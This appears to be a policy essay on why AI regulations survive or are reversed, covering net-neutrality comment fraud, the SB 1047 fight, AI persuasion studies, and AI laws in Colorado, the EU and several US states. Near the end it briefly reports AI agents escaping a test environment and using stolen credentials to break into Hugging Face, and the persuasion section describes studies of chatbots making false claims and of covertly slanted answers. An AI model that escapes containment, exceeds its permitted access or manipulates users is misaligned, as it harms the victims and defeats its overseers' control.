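An industry group called Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules, or about 50 cents per comment. The campaign also produced half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million.

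According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, Broadband for America hired a consultancy, which hired another firm, which hired a small advertising company to find people willing to sign the industry's comments. The advertising company claimed to have found more than 1.5 million, but it had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database and reused most of the rest from an earlier campaign. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, although their campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three contractors paid $4.4 million. New York penalised others in 2023, in a settlement that Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) called far too lenient.

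The fake comments probably didn't change the result. The FCC's chairman had announced his plan before most of them arrived, and *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law doesn't require agencies to weigh the number of comments. The campaign's internal documents described the more modest aim of giving the chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The fake comments also obscured what real people had written. After filtering out the fakes, Stanford CIS (2018) found strong support for net neutrality in both Democratic and Republican districts.

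A large number of messages may have more influence on a local board that usually receives few. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the board had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through a company called CiviClick, while most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. Staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether the messages were theirs. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages.

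Nobody has established how many of the emails were fake. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI platform, but its chief executive denied using AI in this campaign, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The consultant who hired CiviClick said it had made "the ultimate difference", but he has a reason to advertise his own success, just as environmental groups have a reason to blame a defeat on fraud. One changed vote would have produced a tie, though the board also had other reasons for caution, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

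A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reported that regulators had recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and that the group accused of using AI claimed victory. AI can make such campaigns harder to detect by wording every message differently, but the net neutrality contractors faked millions of comments without it.

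### Could SB 1047 have sent developers to jail?

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and a loud campaign against it followed.

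The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim had some basis, because the bill at the time required developers to certify information about their models to the state under penalty of perjury. But according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, perjury in California requires a person to deliberately state something they know is false, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a model would not have committed it.

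Other critics were more careful. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* that "misrepresenting" a model's abilities to the state could lead to jail. That was correct if the developer was lying, but the firm didn't state that condition. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that developers might face a perjury investigation after a criminal misused their model. This was a reasonable worry, since an investigation can be expensive even for someone innocent, but a prosecutor would still have needed evidence of a lie.

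Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. He had also said the bill did not threaten anyone with prison for training or releasing a model. This was accurate, but it could have left readers unaware that the bill contained any criminal penalty.

Many of the other objections were predictions, which are harder to check. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, and claimed there that the bill would let China take the lead in AI. The firm also told Wiener in a letter that the bill would hinder innovation and investment (a16z, 2024). Nobody could prove these predictions false in advance, and supporters of the bill could reasonably believe that it would slow some companies down.

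Disputed claims also gained authority as prominent people repeated them. *Lies and deception*, a commentary by Lovely that strongly favours the bill, traces one example. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, and several members of Congress made claims against the bill that Lovely considers false. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited these critics when she opposed the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter against it. A governor reading these objections might have thought they were independent, although they partly relied on one another.

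The jail claim probably had little to do with the veto. Wiener removed the criminal penalties in August 2024, and Newsom did not mention them in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Later problems with computing thresholds lend some support to the first point, but it can't have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a milder law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

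Broader warnings about harm to the industry may have mattered more. Shortly before the veto, Newsom said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify. Opponents had exaggerated that danger, but it had some basis, since a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener had already amended the bill to exempt such copies from the shutdown duty. Newsom was also hearing from large companies, investors and senior Democrats who opposed the bill for other reasons, so it is impossible to say how much the exaggeration contributed to the veto.

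### Exaggeration by supporters of regulation

People who want stricter rules for AI also exaggerate. In 2023 some campaigners said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humanity would go extinct because it could not control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey in which fewer than 200 researchers had answered that question. A much larger survey the following year found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The campaigners' figure was therefore roughly right, but they stated it with far more confidence than their evidence justified.

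Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* overstated the relative water use of a planned Google data center in Chile by a factor of about 1,000 because of a confusion over units, which Hao later corrected. Such errors can help a restriction pass, but they also give its opponents an easy way to discredit it afterwards. An AI safety law that legislators adopted because of a false story would be especially vulnerable if the story were disproved.

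### AI as a persuader

AI can now make the arguments as well as send the emails. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

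The researchers had another AI model rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups about 30% were inaccurate. When told to focus on information, one version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Lying did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that makes many claims may include false ones because it runs out of good ones. An industry could therefore use AI to argue quite effectively against a rule without saying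 anything false.

Newer AI models can be more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

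However, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The initial effect might be enough for a referendum the following week, but a campaign to turn the public against a law for years would have to keep persuading the same people.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments covering 14,779 British adults. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. An industry group could use AI to find a law's existing opponents and help them write to a regulator. Officials would find these messages harder to dismiss than the fake ones of 2017,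 because real people would have agreed to send them.

All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation. In ordinary life, most people don't ask a chatbot about audit laws. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic threat, a company secretly slanting its chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some voters, it argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose that policy partly because AI developers have an interest in it.

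After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the hidden arguments shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The hidden arguments had little effect mainly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts, 40% of the people in the group never saw a mention of basic income. Frontier AI safety laws would probably come up even less often, so an AI company would have trouble turning its users against one without being obvious about it.

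### How much misinformation explains

Fluoridation is the best evidence that false claims can defeat a measure even when no powerful industry promotes those claims. But voters often decided on fluoridation directly, and it affected their own drinking water. Legislatures and agencies make most AI safety rules, and few voters will ever encounter one. Organised interests influence legislatures and agencies much more than rumours do.

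In the AI and net neutrality cases, the opposition came before the falsehoods. Broadband companies sued to stop net neutrality before their contractors forged any comments. Much of the industry kept opposing SB 1047 after Wiener removed the criminal penalties, which suggests that the threat of jail was never its main concern. Investors would have disliked the bill's cost and legal risk even if everyone had described it accurately.

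Misinformation alone therefore probably explains few reversals of regulation. It can still decide a close vote or get a single clause removed, such as the one on end-of-life discussions, and it gives politicians a more respectable reason to side with an industry. Legislators can limit its effect by leaving out provisions that are easy to misrepresent and add little protection. California's 2025 frontier law relies on civil fines. If SB 1047 had done the same from the start, its opponents could still have called it expensive, but it would have been much harder for them to tell programmers that they might go to prison under it.

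## What has happened to AI rules so far

California's 2025 frontier law is still in force, but governments have repealed, replaced or postponed several other AI rules, some before any company had to comply. Voters asked for very few of these changes.

### Police use of facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known faces. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, protests against police misconduct drew attention to the software's higher error rates for Black faces. In December 2020, New Orleans banned its police from using the software. In 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from using it unless the legislature specifically allowed it.

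Virginia's restriction on police use of facial recognition took effect on July 1, 2021, and lasted exactly a year. The law that replaced it lets police use the technology for a list of purposes, requires software that scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests, and forbids real-time tracking of people in public. New Orleans reversed its ban in July 2022. Murders there had risen from about 120 in 2019 to 218 in 2021, and the mayor and the police wanted the software. The city council voted 4 to 2 to let officers use it when investigating violent crime.

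Public opinion probably contributed to both reversals. Crime had become a more prominent issue, though there is little sign that people had changed their minds about facial recognition. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of the software would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad, so a politician worried about murder took little political risk by allowing it. An AI safety rule could be reversed in the same way if a recession or a military crisis made it look like an obstacle to something voters cared about more.

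San Francisco and Boston kept their bans on facial recognition through the rise in crime. The New Orleans council voted in 2022 to loosen its limits, allowing searches for particular suspects and requiring reports to the council. In 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that use of the technology had gone further than the council had approved. For two years, a private camera network had been scanning faces on the street and sending officers automatic alerts. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

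### President Biden's executive order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later adopted. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports routine, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

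The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump did so within hours of his inauguration, which also ended the reporting duty. Public opinion does not explain the decision. A poll taken just after Biden signed the order found majority support for it, even among Republicans, and few voters would have known what it required. Trump could revoke the order without anyone else's agreement, and presidents in Thrower's data were also more likely to revoke orders signed by a president of the other party.

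The government's testing institute survived, although no law of its own protected it. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute to do much of the testing the order called for, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security, including the risks of foreign AI. That September the center published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

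The institute was probably easier to keep than the order because both parties could use it. It imposed no duties on companies, and an administration worried about China needed people who could test Chinese models. It also had staff and working relationships that a new agency would have needed years to build. But a company can stop cooperating at any time, and a future Commerce secretary could close the center without Congress's approval.

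Some of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI also survived. The White House replaced his policy in April 2025 but still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to check systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed its first AI law in May 2024. The law covered companies that developed or used AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or rent them a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said legislators should amend it because it would create a "complex compliance regime". He then formed a working group to propose changes, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

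Agreeing on the changes took two years. Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in the regular session of 2025. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but legislators could agree only to delay the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The replacement law delayed it again, to January 1, 2027.

The lawsuits came late in this process. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law as unconstitutional. The federal Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required companies to prevent their software from unintentionally treating people differently by race or sex, but it exempted some uses of AI intended to increase diversity.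 The Justice Department argued that both the requirement and the exemption violated the constitutional right to equal protection.

On April 27, a judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law without finding anything wrong with it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. Weiser gave up little, since the legislature was about to rewrite the law.

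Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Its lead sponsor in the Senate, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law. The privacy group EPIC lists the duties that disappeared in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Together with Davis Wright Tremaine's account, this gives the following comparison:

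| Duty in the 2024 law | Under the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Run a risk management programme | Dropped |
| Assess the system's likely impact | Dropped |
| Report to the attorney general | Dropped |
| Give companies that use the system documentation about it | Kept in a lighter form |
| Tell people when AI will influence a decision about them | Kept |
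| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct wrong data | Kept |
| Offer a review by a human | Kept, where "commercially reasonable" |

The dropped duties would have required companies to look for problems before anyone was harmed. The remaining duties mostly help a person who already suspects that a decision was unfair. A rejected job applicant can learn that software ranked her low and ask someone to review the decision, but she can't see whether the software generally ranks women low, and the employer no longer has to check.

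Voters played no visible part in this. The 2024 law had never applied to anyone, so nobody could have resented it or benefited from it. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the rewrite to industry pressure, the xAI lawsuit and Polis's objections. The lawsuit can't have been essential, since Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the law, but it probably weakened the position of legislators who wanted to keep more of the law. Polis had also supported a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which put him at odds with Weiser and 39 other attorneys general.

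Even the milder law may take effect without being enforced, because the court's order also covered any replacement passed in the same session. The order protects companies until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, while Weiser's office was preparing detailed rules for January.

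Colorado's AI law also remained a federal target after legislators repealed it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as partly overridden by federal law. The proposal named the repealed law, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

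### The EU AI Act

The EU also rewrote a broad AI law before its main duties began, but kept much more of the original. The AI Act applies in stages. It banned a few practices from February 2025 and introduced duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission itself proposed a delay, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules. The European Parliament and national governments agreed on the final text in June 2026, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk deadline. The law firm Cooley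 sets out the dates:

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
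| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The EU AI Office's enforcement powers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The delay can permanently exempt some products from the rules. A high-risk system already lawfully on sale when the rules begin can stay on sale without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027, for example, can go on selling it for years under the old conditions. The 16 extra months allow more products to qualify for this exemption, although AI software changes so often that many of them may lose it.

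The amendment also removed some duties. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which will have to meet safety requirements under a separate machinery law. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI. Instead, governments are supposed to help them with this. But Parliament and the national governments rejected the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Without registration, outsiders could not easily have spotted a company that had wrongly exempted itself.

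Developers of general-purpose models still have to document their models, publish a summary of their training data and follow EU copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026, as scheduled. The amendment also gave it sole responsibility for most systems that a developer builds on its own model.

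The new prohibition is the only change that public anger seems to have influenced. In January 2026 there was an international outcry after users of the social network X got Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Commission's proposal from the previous November had contained no ban on this, but legislators added one. It covers apps made for this purpose, as well as any general image generator that people can easily and predictably get to produce such pictures, if its developer has not taken reasonable precautions.

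There was no comparable public demand for the delay. In an EU survey published in early 2025, 84% of respondents said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Companies and several governments wanted more time, and they had a good argument because the technical standards were missing. Voters could understand the popular parts of the amendment but were unlikely to notice the parts that helped industry.

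### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

No state has yet repealed or weakened a frontier AI law that had taken effect. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for these companies.

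California made its compromises before SB 53 passed. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53, which Anthropic then endorsed. The companies that SB 53 regulates therefore had less reason to attack it after it passed than the many businesses covered by Colorado's law had to attack that law.

New York's RAISE Act became law after a last-minute compromise. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to combine the two texts. Hochul signed the original bill in December on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27,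 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The original New York bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The final law has no such ban, and its highest fine is $3 million. But it is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

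Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Polis had made a similar complaint in Colorado, and both states then replaced much of what their legislatures had first passed. The two cases differed mainly in timing, since Hochul negotiated before she signed, while Polis signed first and spent two years negotiating. Colorado's rewrite looked like a retreat and New York's looked like the end of the legislative process, even though New York's bill also lost its strongest provision.

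Illinois copied the model and strengthened it, adding annual outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after the House passed it unanimously and all but five senators supported it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't start until a year later, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

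OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, though both would have preferred a federal law. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". A company that already complies in California can use much of the same work in Illinois. TechNet, the technology trade association, objected to the audits because no national standards existed for them. Dougherty reports that Scott Wisor of the campaign group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out a different weakness. The auditor checks only whether a company is following its own safety plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass.

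Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, so no large developer can ignore them. The laws therefore have more influence than one would expect from states with about 20% of the population. That influence also gives opponents a reason to seek a single federal law that would override all three.

Public opinion's contribution is harder to judge. General support for regulation made the bills easy to vote for, and Illinois Republicans evidently saw no advantage in opposing one. But Colorado had the same general support. The companies' consent seems to better explain why the frontier laws met so little resistance, and legislators got that consent by keeping the duties modest and the fines low.

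### Attempts to block state laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended most state AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

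Senators disliked the moratorium less than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and he was going to lose. Still, 40 attorneys general and many Republican governors opposed it, and polls found that far more voters opposed it than supported it. Child safety campaigners were especially effective, because the moratorium threatened state laws protecting children online. This is one of the few cases in which public opinion and organised groups were clearly on the same side and won.

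Congress also left a ban on state AI laws out of its annual defence bill that December. President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them. The White House said it would not target laws that prevented fraud or protected consumers and children.

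The order had little direct effect at first. By June 2026, ABC News had found no sign that the administration had withheld any money. In Colorado, the Justice Department had only joined a lawsuit that xAI had already started. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of them came from Republicans.

Private pressure on legislators may have achieved more. In Utah, Doug Fiefia withdrew the AI transparency bill that the White House had pressed him to drop. The setback may be temporary. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the next session.

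Courts outside Colorado have not given opponents much help either. xAI also sued over a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and a judge refused to block the law while the case continued. xAI had appealed by July 2026. In Minnesota, the company challenged a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. xAI has appealed that decision too.

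Of these three lawsuits, only Colorado's led to a pause, and the state had agreed to it. The Minnesota court based its decision largely on the company's delay, so the decision is weak evidence of whether the ban is constitutional. A higher court could still rule against the states, and a strong free-speech ruling could threaten disclosure requirements in many AI laws at once.

By late November 2026 the argument in Washington had moved away from banning state laws altogether. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden some state laws on AI developers for three years. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding weaker state laws but keeping stricter ones, which Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption" in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves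 the prospects for her version. The technology industry still wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued on December 1 that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses.

State officials of both parties have kept pressing for a federal law that leaves states some power. In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately and preserve states' ability to oversee the industry. Their letter cited an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also acted unlawfully online, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans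 With Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

### Improvised controls on new models

The Trump administration began restricting frontier models through the export controls on Anthropic and the managed OpenAI launch that Constantin described. In one respect, these controls went further than Biden's revoked order, which did not give officials a say in how a company launched a model.

The episode shows that a government can abolish a safety rule and still want what the rule was meant to achieve. As models became more useful for cyberattacks, officials who had opposed regulation found reasons to intervene. Anthropic had described its model Mythos as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. A president who takes office when such models exist may be unwilling to leave their release entirely to companies, regardless of the party platform.

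But controls of this kind are among the least durable. Congress has not passed a law that sets out when the government may delay a frontier model, what a developer must prove or how quickly officials must decide. So the administration could drop the controls at any time, or apply them to one company and not its competitor. The public also has little reason to defend them, because people can't easily tell whether officials stopped a dangerous release or punished a company they disliked.

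Public opinion was at most a background influence here. Most Americans wanted more regulation, but no public campaign had asked for these measures.

### Why some rules lasted

Most of the public supported regulating AI in almost every case, so majority support can't explain which rules survived. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules lost far more than the frontier laws did. One difference is that the Colorado and EU rules covered many more businesses. Like the American regulatory laws of the 1970s, they gave many industries a reason to complain, whereas the frontier laws affected only a few developers, some of which had endorsed them.

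The EU amendment allows a better comparison, because the same legislators considered both kinds of rule together. They postponed the high-risk rules and left the duties on general-purpose models alone. The number of companies affected is only one possible reason for the difference. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, and most of the large developers had signed a code of practice that explained how to comply. The duties on high-risk systems had not taken effect, and the technical standards for them were not ready. Finishing the standards on time might have saved the original deadline, even though thousands of businesses disliked it.

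Rules that have not yet taken effect seem especially easy to change. Colorado's 2024 law, the EU's high-risk rules, the Commerce Department's reporting regulation and the first version of the RAISE Act all failed or changed before any company had to obey them. Virginia's limit on facial recognition is an exception, because legislators replaced it after it had been in force for months.

A rule's durability also seems to depend on what it demands, though this is hard to separate from who supports it. Disclosure requirements have mostly survived, and have done better than requirements to prevent harm. Colorado kept its notice requirements but dropped its duty of care, and New York kept incident reporting but dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Europe is a partial counterexample, because developers of the most powerful models there must still reduce serious risks, and the new ban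 on sexual images requires precautions. The harm that led to the ban was visible, the victims were sympathetic, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the product.

This evidence comes from about ten cases, several of which are closely related. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, so the three states' laws are not independent evidence that the model works. All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so no frontier law has yet faced a hostile majority in its own state. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the other two have not yet taken effect. Some researchers count a law as durable only if it has survived at least one electoral cycle, which none of these laws has done yet.

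## Legal designs that make a rule harder to undo

When drafting a law, legislators can guard against a future hostile majority by making it harder to change than an ordinary law, which is called entrenchment. *The Quest for Durability* lists several ways to do this, including long-term targets, independent agencies and requirements that make companies invest in complying, but all of them have weak points.

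### The legal form of a rule

A rule is usually harder to undo if more people had to agree to it in the first place. In the United States, the main options look like this:

| Legal form | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A decision by the company |
| Executive order | The president's signature |
| Agency rule | Usually a new round of public comment, and reasons a court will accept |
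| Statute | Votes in both chambers and a signature, or enough votes to override a veto |
| Voter initiative (in California) | Another public vote, unless the initiative lets legislators amend it |
| Treaty | In practice, notice of withdrawal from the president |

Companies can adopt a pledge quickly, but they can also miss or drop it. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They reached about 154, and the EU replaced the agreement with a binding regulation. Kaplan discusses a similar idea for AI from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would adopt common limits on their models, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A developer that fell behind its competitors would have a strong reason to abandon its promise.

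The US government's rules for its own use of AI show how a statute can make a rule harder to undo. Agencies have had to list the AI systems they use since December 2020, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). A 2024 memorandum also required agencies to tell people when AI had affected a decision about them, but the White House dropped that requirement when it replaced the memorandum in April 2025. Congress had put the listing requirement into a statute in 2022, but not the notice requirement. Legal form can't be the whole explanation, though, because the new memorandum kept an appeal process that also came from the 2024 memorandum.

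Agency rules are especially vulnerable when they are new. Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority, and the agency then can't issue a similar one without a new law. In 2017 Congress canceled privacy rules for internet providers that the FCC had adopted about five months earlier.

Treaties are easier to leave than to join. Two-thirds of the U.S. Senate must approve a treaty, but President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. Fear of how other countries would respond is a treaty's main protection.

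The difficulty of passing statutes protects bad laws as well as good ones. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They conclude that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would probably stay in place, with no substantial federal law to fill the gap.

### Giving reasons for repeal

An agency that repeals its own rule has to explain why, and a court can reject the explanation. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The opinion describes about 60 official notices in which regulators had imposed, amended, withdrawn and reimposed the requirement. The version in dispute dated from 1977 and was due to start with large cars of the 1982 model year, but the Reagan administration withdrew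 it in 1981.

The regulators argued that the rule would no longer do much good. They had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but the companies now planned to use automatic belts in about 99%. Drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them that way, so the regulators thought it unreasonable to make the industry spend about $1 billion. The justices unanimously found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court held that an agency must give a "reasoned analysis" when it withdraws a rule, which is more than it must give when it declines to adopt one.

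The decision saved the requirement but did not prevent a delay. According to a later brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, the new phase-in began in September 1986, five years after the original deadline.

A determined government can still repeal a rule if it prepares its case properly. The Court described its review as narrow, and four justices added that a change of administration was a reasonable basis for reconsidering a rule's costs and benefits. In 2009 the Court said an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one.

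Congress doesn't have to give reasons for undoing a rule, and an agency that drops an unfinished rule rarely has to defend that decision in court. The Commerce Department's reporting rule for AI developers was unprotected because it was unfinished. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months, and none of the affected developers that commented had objected to the basic idea. If the department had finished the rule in 2024, later officials would have had to justify removing this very small burden.

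### One-way amendments in California's privacy law

California voters can pass laws directly, and legislators can't change these laws without another public vote unless the text allows it. Proposition 24, a privacy initiative that voters approved in November 2020, lets legislators amend it by an ordinary majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. In the California Secretary of State's voter guide, the initiative's supporters promised to make it "much harder to weaken privacy".

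According to the text published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, the initiative also protects the law by creating that agency and guaranteeing it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. If state officials refuse to defend the law in court, another state agency can do so.

The one-way clause depends on judges to decide whether a disputed amendment helps or harms privacy. It also restricts legislators but not the agency. In 2025 the agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses and Governor Newsom objected, without needing a legislative vote. Congress could also override the whole law.

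### How ride-hailing companies protected their own law

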